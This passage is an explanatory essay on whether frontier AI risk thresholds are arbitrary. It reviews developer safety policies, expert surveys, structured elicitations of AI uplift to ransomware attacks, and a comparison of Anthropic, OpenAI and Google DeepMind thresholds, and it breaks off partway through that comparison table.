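# Empirical tests of whether frontier AI risk thresholds are arbitrary

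## What thresholds are for and what would make one arbitrary

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, and some governments that regulate those companies, have set thresholds, which are levels at which a model calls for further assessment, stronger safeguards, reporting or a halt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. By March 2026 eleven other companies had followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on these policies for their own rules. Critics object that the thresholds are arbitrary because the science of AI risk is too immature for anyone to know where they belong. The dispute has relied mostly on argument, although a good part of it depends on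 questions that evidence could answer.

Developers fix lines before a model exists partly for the sake of lead time. Safeguards against theft of a model, or against its use for weapons, can take many months to build, and a company that starts when the danger appears starts too late. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, makes this case and adds that without thresholds, safety decisions tend to become ad hoc. Temptation comes into it too. A company with a finished model on its hands has every incentive to find the risk acceptable, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a limit chosen beforehand leaves less room for motivated reasoning afterwards. (They concede that the pressure then moves elsewhere: the company now has a reason to come up with a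 low estimate.)

### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk". A capability threshold is something a model can do. One example in Anthropic's current policy is compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm. The standard example comes from American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no frontier AI company with a clear risk threshold.

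The easier a threshold is to measure, the less closely it tracks harm. Anyone with the training records can count the operations used to train a model, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The probability of mass death is what people care about, but nobody can estimate it well. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger, and risk as the standard that should govern the other two once risk estimates improve.

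### One threshold, three judgements

A threshold of any type rests on judgements about how much harm is acceptable, which capability would produce that harm, and which test score shows the capability. People often argue about thresholds as though there were only one judgement to get right or wrong, so it helps to follow an invented example through all three.

A developer setting a threshold for biological weapons might start with the harm and decide that its model may add at most one in a million per year to the chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. This is a value judgement, which no experiment could show to be correct. Established industries differ widely on comparable figures. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. At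 a workshop that the UK AI Security Institute held with the OECD, an intergovernmental body, experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power accepted that thresholds are full of value judgements. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that they also thought exact-looking probabilities can hide these judgements.

Next the developer needs a causal claim. Which capability would add one in a million? To answer, it builds a risk model, a map of the steps from the AI's help to the deaths. In the simplest version

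added risk per year = n × (p₁ − p₀) × q

where n is the number of serious attempts each year by people who would use the model, p₀ is their chance of making a working weapon without it, p₁ is their chance with it, and q is the chance that a working weapon kills a thousand people. The difference p₁ − p₀ is the uplift: the increase in what a person can do with the model compared with the tools otherwise available. Say the developer guesses that n is 1 and q is one in a hundred. Then the model reaches the limit when it raises a novice's chance of success by one in ten thousand. If n is really 10, the permitted uplift shrinks to one in a hundred thousand. The developer has little to go on for n, and what information exists about would-be attackers probably sits with intelligence agencies.

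The remaining problem is measurement. An uplift of one in ten thousand is far too small to detect, because a trial that gave the model to 30,000 novices would produce, on average, only three extra successes, and nobody is going to run a trial that large. So the developer writes "substantial help to a novice" into its policy and picks an indicator, such as a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting on which working virologists average (say) 40 per cent. It sets the cut-off at that average, and when a new model scores 43 per cent, it applies the safeguards. The experts' average is a sensible reference point, but its connection with the harm can't be calculated, so the cut-off has very little to do with the original risk of one in a million.

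Developers mostly skip the first step and start from the capability. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but seldom asked how likely that was. Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still listed the link between acceptance criteria and actual harms as unsolved. The causal claim is also often incomplete. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that many company thresholds don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. This difference completely changes p₀ and p₁ in the formula above. Sometimes the cut-off is missing too. A reviewer in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a framework that names two public biology benchmarks but gives no score that would cause concern.

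### What "arbitrary" could mean

A critic who calls a threshold arbitrary might have any of three complaints in mind, and they need different evidence.

The line may be **unjustified**, meaning that no reasons support putting it there; **unstable**, meaning that equally competent people would put it somewhere else; or **uninformative**, meaning that crossing it is weak evidence about risk. A line can have one of these faults without having all three. Two auditors with the same records will agree on whether a model passed 10^25 operations, so that line is very stable when applied, but it could still be a poor guide to danger. A developer could also copy a competitor's cut-off without thinking and happen to choose a good one.

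A proposal from late 2026 shows how a precise threshold can be uninformative. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

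Pachocki had also named this weakness, and loss was never meant to be the only measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that developers could game such a limit, though less easily than a "safety case" (a written argument that a model is safe), because a loss figure is concrete. So a measure can gain stability by giving up information, and someone who complains only that a threshold is "arbitrary" hasn't said whether they want it to be more stable or more informative.

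A threshold can be non-arbitrary even if risk rises smoothly and the exact cutoff is a convention. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is an example. Nothing changes abruptly at 50, and the number is round because round numbers are easy to remember. The limit is still justified, because there are good reasons for one somewhere near 50 in a street with pedestrians. It is reasonably stable, because traffic engineers working separately would probably choose something close. Speed is also informative, because a car doing 80 is more dangerous than a car doing 40. The same goes for heatwaves and floods, where people need a point at which to act and any point within a sensible band will serve.

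Regulators of risky industries round off in this way. Koessler and colleagues recount that the American rules for rocket launches once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, though the old limits added up to 90. Nobody could defend choosing 100 over 90 on safety grounds, but rounding a limit this slightly doesn't require such a defense.

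Convention can therefore justify a threshold only if risk varies little across the range of cut-offs that competent people would choose. If they would all put the bioweapon cut-off between 35 and 45 per cent, and models at either end of that range pose about the same danger, then 40 is a reasonable convention, like a speed limit. If they would put it anywhere from 20 to 90 per cent, and models at the top of that range are a thousand times as dangerous as those at the bottom, convention can't justify the choice of 40.

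### The maturity dispute

Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks that the science is mature. They disagree about what to do in the meantime.

Koessler and colleagues want society's tolerance for harm stated openly as a risk threshold, because only risk thresholds refer directly to what people want to avoid. With deaths or dollars as a common unit, a company can also check whether it is being ten times stricter about cyberattacks than about pathogens. But they list many difficulties, including that there is little data on past incidents, that the worst events are rare by nature, and that knowledge is split between companies, which understand the models, and governments, which understand the attackers. They advise letting risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for now. They answer the objection that acceptable risk is too hard to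 settle by arguing that companies already settle it implicitly each time they release a model.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for capability thresholds on practical grounds. Capabilities are more directly related to harm than a count of operations is, and evaluators can test for them today, which they can't do for a probability of catastrophe. The Forum calls this an "effective compromise" and admits that it doesn't yet have a settled way to determine when a model has crossed a threshold. Its members have an obvious interest in rules that they write and apply themselves, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Waiting for reliable risk estimates before setting any threshold would leave none in place during the years when one might matter most. A participant at the OECD workshop made the related point that nuclear power was also a new industry when people began to discuss thresholds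 for it.

The harshest criticism comes from people who think the dangers are larger. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. (All three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though in a series of personal views.) They found no company that stated how much risk it would accept after all its safeguards were in place. They also object that companies treat an evaluation score below the cut-off as proof that a capability is absent, when the score is only a lower bound because someone may later coax more out of the model. Engineers usually address this kind of problem with a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for one, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave it out.

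Collman and colleagues want every developer to put numbers on its uncertainty, even if the numbers are guesses, and to stop when the total is too high. A counterargument, which Ziosi and colleagues draw from the risk management literature, is that a number can make wide uncertainty look falsely precise. Both sides have a point. Others can challenge a guess if it comes with its range and reasoning, but they will mostly just repeat a bare "one in a million".

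Anthropic's experience is the most awkward for defenders of preset thresholds, because the company had tried harder than most to make them work. When it announced a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had clearly come near some thresholds, but its staff could not tell whether the models had passed them, a situation the company called the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, the models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such a study ends.

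Besides the ambiguity, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and higher-level safeguards that no company could readily achieve alone, so the rewrite should not be read as an admission that thresholds are arbitrary. Williams and Freund take the main justification to be the difficulty of acting alone, since a company that slows down by itself merely falls behind. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare a high threshold crossed, because doing so would have brought very costly measures or even a pause. The new policy drops the implied promise to pause and presents some of the strictest safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry. It keeps capability thresholds and adds regular public reports on overall risk. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four further revisions by July.

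In the invented bioweapon threshold, the zone of ambiguity is a failure of measurement, though the value and the causal claim might both be fine. The same ignorance led people to opposite conclusions. Collman and colleagues think that a developer who can't tell whether a line has been crossed should become much more cautious. Anthropic did switch on safeguards as a precaution, but decided that it could not sustain the larger promises alone. Evidence about thresholds can show how bad the ignorance is, but it won't resolve that disagreement.

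### Agreement, forecasts and hindsight

The most direct test of whether a threshold is arbitrary is whether independent experts agree on it. Researchers give them the same question or evidence and check whether they draw the line in the same place, or reach the same verdict on whether a model has crossed it, more often than chance would produce. Someone who thinks the science is good enough should expect the answers to cluster, at least among people who know the field, and the remaining spread to shrink when the wording improves, while a sceptic should expect the answers to stay scattered. The test detects instability, but agreement is limited evidence that a threshold isn't arbitrary, because experts can share a mistake or copy one another. Koessler and colleagues note that most regulators seem to have taken their risk thresholds from other industries, which may be why so many use one in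 a million per year for an individual's risk of death.

Forecasts test whether anyone can predict roughly when models will reach a threshold, which is necessary if the reason for setting it in advance is to gain time. If a developer expects a capability in 2030 and it arrives in 2025, the lead time that was supposed to justify the threshold never existed. Defenders of thresholds should expect forecasting errors to be short compared with the time it takes to build safeguards, while critics should expect errors of years or questions too vague to resolve. Researchers can also ask forecasters how much the risk would rise if a model crossed the threshold. Forecasters who answer "hardly at all" regard the threshold as uninformative, although this is only their opinion about the risk.

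Retrospective review goes back to past decisions with later evidence in hand. A decision to treat a threshold as crossed, and to apply the measures attached to it, is a trigger. The review asks whether triggers and danger went together, which makes it the best check on whether a line is informative, and it can also show whether the reasons that people gave at the time held up. Defenders should expect a decent match. Critics should expect little or none. Anthropic's laboratory trial suggests a third outcome that would please neither, where the later evidence is as unclear as the earlier evidence was. A past decision can fall into any of four boxes:

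| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Correct trigger: safeguards meet a real danger | **False alarm**: cost and delay for no gain in safety |
| **No trigger** | **Miss**: a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed | Correct restraint: no needless burden |

"Danger" in the table has to mean what the model could have done without the extra safeguards. Otherwise, every case where the safeguards prevented an attack would look like a false alarm.

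A lower cut-off gives fewer misses and more false alarms, and science cannot settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that different parties will tolerate different errors. Let p be the probability that the danger is present, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm. Triggering is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore trigger at a 1 per cent chance of danger, while someone who thinks them equally bad should wait for 50 per cent. So a precautionary trigger can be the right decision even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Two experts can also interpret the evidence identically but set very different thresholds, so a test of agreement has to collect their probability estimates as well as their verdicts.

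## Whether experts agree: a survey of 166 people and a panel on cyber risk

Most AI models never come near a threshold, which makes it easy to overstate how well experts agree about the few that do. Suppose that two judges each examine the same 20 models and decide which of them have crossed a threshold for biological weapons. Each judge says "crossed" for two models, and they pick the same model only once:

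| | Judge B: crossed | Judge B: not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: crossed** | 1 | 1 |
| **Judge A: not crossed** | 1 | 17 |

The judges agreed on 18 of the 20 models, a raw agreement of 90 per cent, but 17 of those 18 were models that worried neither of them. If each judge had chosen two models at random, both would have chosen a given model with probability 0.1 × 0.1, and both would have passed over it with probability 0.9 × 0.9. They would therefore have agreed on 82 per cent of the models on average.

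Interrater agreement is the agreement between independent judges beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure of it is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa divides the judges' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. In the example, it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing gives 0 on average. If the judges had picked no models in common, they would still have agreed on 16 of the 20, or 80 per cent, but kappa would have been −0.11.

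Kappa has its own drawbacks. If each judge had said "crossed" for ten of the 20 models, and they had again agreed on 18, kappa would be 0.80, although the raw agreement is still 90 per cent. A kappa from a set of mostly harmless models is therefore hard to compare with one from a set of borderline cases. Kappa is also unstable in small samples, and there aren't many frontier models to judge. Changing one verdict in the table above could lower kappa to −0.07 or raise it to 0.77. There is also no mathematical rule for how high kappa should be. Researchers often call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", following a 1977 scale whose divisions were described as "clearly arbitrary" by the statisticians who published it, Richard Landis and Gary Koch.

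Researchers need several people's verdicts on the same cases to calculate kappa, and they have seldom collected such verdicts for AI thresholds. They have mostly asked experts about principles and probabilities instead, and for those questions the spread of the answers shows how much the experts agree.

### Agreement on principles

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the first expert survey on AI thresholds, by the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research organisation) and the University of Oxford. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part. Among those who gave a sector, academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter. Every question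 was optional, and only 112 to 114 people answered the last ones.

The respondents rated 98 statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"). These are some of the mean scores:

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
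| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| There should be exactly two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
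| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted outsiders to be able to check thresholds, and they strongly opposed letting companies set them alone. Their preferences about how to construct a threshold were weaker. They gave similar, lukewarm scores to basing a risk threshold on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Nearly a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed that there should be two tiers of risk thresholds, and almost a third took no side on whether a threshold should be a number or a range of numbers.

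The experts don't seem to have split into two strongly opposed groups, though such a split could also produce a mean near zero. The largest standard deviation that Schuett and colleagues report is 0.97, for the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute. Random answers would give 1.41, and an even split between the two extremes would give 2. If the answers are taken at face value, the experts leaned mildly in different directions or had no firm view.

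Some of the strong agreement may also be weaker than it looks. The statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" had a mean score of 1.47, one of the highest in the survey. Schuett and colleagues point out that respondents could take this to mean either that a threshold should survive changes in technology or that it should be updated often. Two people could therefore both answer "strongly agree" while disagreeing about whether the threshold should change.

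The survey's most important limitation is that respondents did not set any thresholds themselves. The statements cover who should set thresholds, what they should be based on and what should happen when a model exceeds one. The survey can't show that thresholds are stable, because people who want a threshold to be justified may still set it at very different levels.

Respondents agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (mean 1.23), that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21), and that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13). They still thought that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22). On whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release, the mean was 0.00. So on the whole they accepted the sceptics' view that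 the science is immature but still wanted thresholds, though not automatic ones. However, Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that they are.

Respondents from the private sector differed from the others on a few statements. On average, they slightly disagreed that compute thresholds should pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others agreed (0.79). They were also less convinced that the limits of evaluations make capability thresholds difficult (0.67 against 1.45). They may know the evaluations better, or they may have an interest in thinking well of them. This comparison may rest on as few as 12 people from industry and 33 from elsewhere, because every industry mean the paper reports for it is a rounded multiple of 1/12 and every other mean is a rounded multiple of 1/33.

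### Agreement on probabilities

A later and larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), did ask for probabilities. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

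If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the most severe risks, the highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

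These results would be a weak basis for a threshold. With mitigation, 13 risks fell from above 10 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues say they used 10 per cent only as a reference level for comparison, and that small changes in their definitions of the levels of harm could have moved individual risks across it. A regulator who adopted 10 per cent as a limit would be relying on those definitions, perhaps without knowing it.

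The averages are also weak evidence of agreement. The 95 per cent interval for dangerous capabilities, a fairly narrow 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, reflects uncertainty in the panel's mean, not how widely its members' estimates vary. If half the experts answered 1 per cent and half answered 42, the mean would also be 21.5 per cent, and with enough experts the interval around it would be narrow.

Experts who give the same figure may be thinking of different events. One might have a pandemic in mind and another a $100 billion fraud, since both count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues raise this problem, and add that the different kinds of harm at one level might not be equally bad. The survey's questions may be specific enough for setting priorities among 24 risks, but deciding whether a particular model has crossed a risk threshold requires a much more specific question.

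### From a test score to a ransom

The question would have to connect something evaluators can measure with a harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes this connection as the weak point of current cyber thresholds, many of which rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to make the connection by asking experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, though human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one of them.

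In that scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in a web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands about $100,000. The expected damage per year from all such attacks is

damage = N × a × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ) × D

where N is the number of criminal groups, a is the number of attacks that each group attempts in a year, and D is the damage from one successful attack. Each s is the chance of completing one step of the attack, given that the step before it succeeded. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and include getting into the network, gaining an administrator's privileges and moving from one machine to another. The researchers first filled in every factor for a world without useful AI, drawing on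 crime statistics, past cases and an expert reviewer.

The researchers chose two benchmarks as their indicator. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench is a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark for the human experts. One of the harder BountyBench tasks concerns a flaw in Gunicorn, a program for running websites. The researchers would ask an expert to imagine an AI that reliably (more than nine times out of ten) solves this task and all the easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. The expert would then estimate the criminals' chance of getting into the company's network with the AI's help.

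The experts worked through these questions under the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies between the first two. They also write down their reasons.
2. The experts meet online to discuss the estimates. Practised forecasters run the meeting and probe the reasoning.
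3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates. Nobody has to move towards the group.
4. The researchers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The last step preserves the experts' disagreement instead of averaging their estimates. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a total. It repeats this many times, and the totals form a distribution. If one expert expects ten times as much damage as another, the distribution includes both views.

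Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert had to make 50 separate judgements, twice.

### How far apart the nine were

The nine experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the size of the damage, than for probabilities. The estimates of quantities also varied more as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of this is arithmetic, because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of criminals has no such limit. But Murray and colleagues think part of it is real uncertainty about what an AI that solves very hard puzzles would mean for crime.

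Some experts at the meeting doubted that AI would bring many new criminals into ransomware, because the hardest part of joining an operation is getting accepted. LockBit, a well-known operation, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could work without an established operation by using old, freely available ransomware code. Someone answered that victims pay more readily when they recognise the attacker's name.

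The experts mostly agreed about breaking into the network. They thought an AI that could solve only the easier benchmark tasks would hardly help an attacker, but that success might be close to certain with one that could solve the later tasks, which involve the kind of flaw that lets an attacker in. They disagreed much more about whether the victim would end up paying. Many found it hard to draw any conclusion about ransom negotiations from a test of hacking skill, since an AI that is excellent at code may not be good at persuasion. This is roughly what one would expect if the disagreement came from the difference between the skill the benchmark tests and the harm the experts were asked to predict.

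Modest differences between experts' estimates become large when the factors are multiplied. If one expert's figure were 30 per cent higher than a colleague's on each of nine factors, neither would consider the other unreasonable on any single factor, but the first expert's total would be more than ten times the second's. In the ransomware results, a few very high totals pulled the mean above the range that contained the middle half of the distribution. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set a risk threshold in dollars per year, because the threshold would apply to the total.

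A sensible expert who finds that everyone else disagrees might at least admit to being less sure. Murray and colleagues checked this by correlating each expert's distance from the group's mean with the width of the range that the same expert had given. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. So some experts gave wider ranges where they stood apart from the group, and others were about as confident when they were alone as when they had company. (The majority could of course be wrong, in which case the confident outlier is the one to listen to.)

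Because human experts are scarce, the researchers also tried simulated ones. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different descriptions of a cybersecurity expert and had it answer as each of them. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but the simulated estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did, which is unsurprising because all five were the same model.

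The simulated experts supplied the AI estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human checked them for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one says "significant uplift" and another says "moderate".

### What discussion did in the pilot

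An earlier pilot by much of the same team, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows how discussion affects expert estimates. The researchers asked experts about one step in an attack on a large American corporation, whether a criminal group manages to create working malware, and told them that the chance without AI was 25 per cent. The experts then considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team had needed. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it.

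Eleven people accepted the invitation and nine turned up. The researchers left out two who had misunderstood the question, and two more had to leave halfway. The researchers had split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. Each group had members from the public and private sectors, and both saw the same material. The table gives the range of estimates in each group before and after discussion, and the difference between the two groups' means, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

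| Hardest task the AI can solve (fastest human time) | Group A, before → after | Group B, before → after | Distance between means |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 27–35% → 28–29% | 25–75% → 25.5–30% | 12 → 1 points |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 35–55% → 35–45% | 25–30% → 27–28% | 16 → 14 points |
| Unbreakable (about 2 hours) | 30–50% → 32–45% | 30% → 30% | 10 → 9 points |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (about 4 hours) | 40–60% → 55–60% | 32–35% → 33% | 18 → 25 points |
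| Frog WAF (5.5 hours) | 65–75% → 70–75% | 37–38% → 38% | 33 → 34 points |

Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, as the protocol's supporters would hope. On the easiest task, one member of Group B lowered their estimate from 75 per cent to 30, and on the fourth task, Group A's range shrank from 20 points to 5. But on the two hardest tasks the gap between the groups widened, slightly on one and substantially on the other. On the hardest task, Group A largely agreed on about 70 per cent while Group B agreed almost perfectly on 38, so the results from either group alone would have suggested that experts agree.

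Each group had settled on its own interpretation of the puzzles. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that competition puzzles are neat and isolated while real malware development is messy, so solving them shows little. By the last task, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus more on whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less on whether it was hard.

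If a developer had promised stronger safeguards once AI help raised the criminals' chance of success from 25 per cent to at least 35 per cent, the two groups would trigger them at different points. Going by the mean estimates after discussion, Group A would trigger the safeguards for an AI that can solve Network Tools, which took the fastest humans 42 minutes. Group B would wait for one that can solve Frog WAF, which took five and a half hours. The groups would agree on whether the threshold had been met at two of the five levels, or 40 per cent. Chance alone would give 32 per cent agreement, so kappa is about 0.12. With five cases and a handful of people this is only an illustration, but the two panels would have applied the same precise threshold at very different levels of AI capability.

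### Reading the results in both directions

Experts may disagree because they want different things or weigh misses and false alarms differently, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the science is immature. Such differences could explain some of the survey's lukewarm scores, because whether to use cost-benefit analysis is partly a moral question.

Differences in values explain much less of the disagreement in the pilot, where experts estimated a criminal group's chance of success rather than judging how much risk was acceptable. A cautious person might estimate a higher chance, but the reasons the groups gave were about hacking puzzles and criminals. Their 34-point gap on the hardest task is therefore better evidence for the sceptics than anything in the survey.

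Vague wording is a more serious alternative explanation for the disagreement. Participants wanted to know how well the company was defended, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve a task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering under different assumptions. The later procedure partly fixed this by defining reliability and describing the attackers and the target in detail. That should remove disagreement about what the question means, but it doesn't settle whether an AI's performance on puzzles predicts its usefulness for real crime. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. If the two groups' risk estimates converged after such a study, the disagreement would have come from missing evidence.

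Agreement can mislead just as easily, because people who have read the same paper don't reach its conclusions fully independently. The survey's respondents ended up close to the position that Koessler and colleagues had argued for a few months earlier, that decisions shouldn't rest on compute alone and that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They may have done so because the position is right. But Schuett also co-wrote that earlier paper, the survey took several of its definitions from it, and researchers who had drafted the paper commented on the questionnaire. Participants in a public consultation that ran alongside the survey also recommended the paper more often than any other source.

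Anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number one hears, can also make people agree without knowledge. Everyone in the pilot started from 25 per cent, and Group B never moved far from it. The fixed order of the tasks may have had the opposite effect, since some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. In the ransomware study, the expert reviewers received a finished model with its numbers filled in, and Murray and colleagues worry that this drew the reviewers towards those numbers.

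Murray and colleagues ran one test that suggests experts don't simply accept the estimates they are shown. Before sending a draft to one of their cybersecurity reviewers, they falsified three of its twelve probabilities and wrote false reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. But this was only one expert, and a deliberately falsified number is probably easier to catch than a plausible mistake.

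## Whether three companies drew the same lines

The experts on those panels answered questions about hypothetical AI systems, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had to write thresholds for their own models. All three companies worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, so comparing their policies is a rough natural test of whether thresholds are stable. If the dangers indicate where a threshold belongs, three expert teams should have set similar ones.

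Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the three policies and tried to turn them into common limits that an outsider could check. When they published in July 2026, two of the policies they used already had newer versions. Anthropic had reworded its thresholds for novel weapons and AI research by 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has extra "tracked" levels for risks that appear below its main thresholds, though none for cyber. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still its main policy, alongside the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet new laws. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the main policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

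The table follows Anterola and colleagues, except that it uses Anthropic's newer wording. OpenAI defines two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a "Critical" model could open new ones.

| | Anthropic (v3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (v2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (v3.0, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does so unaided against many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale |
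| **Known biological weapons** | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| **Novel biological weapons** | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering unaided | No separate threshold |
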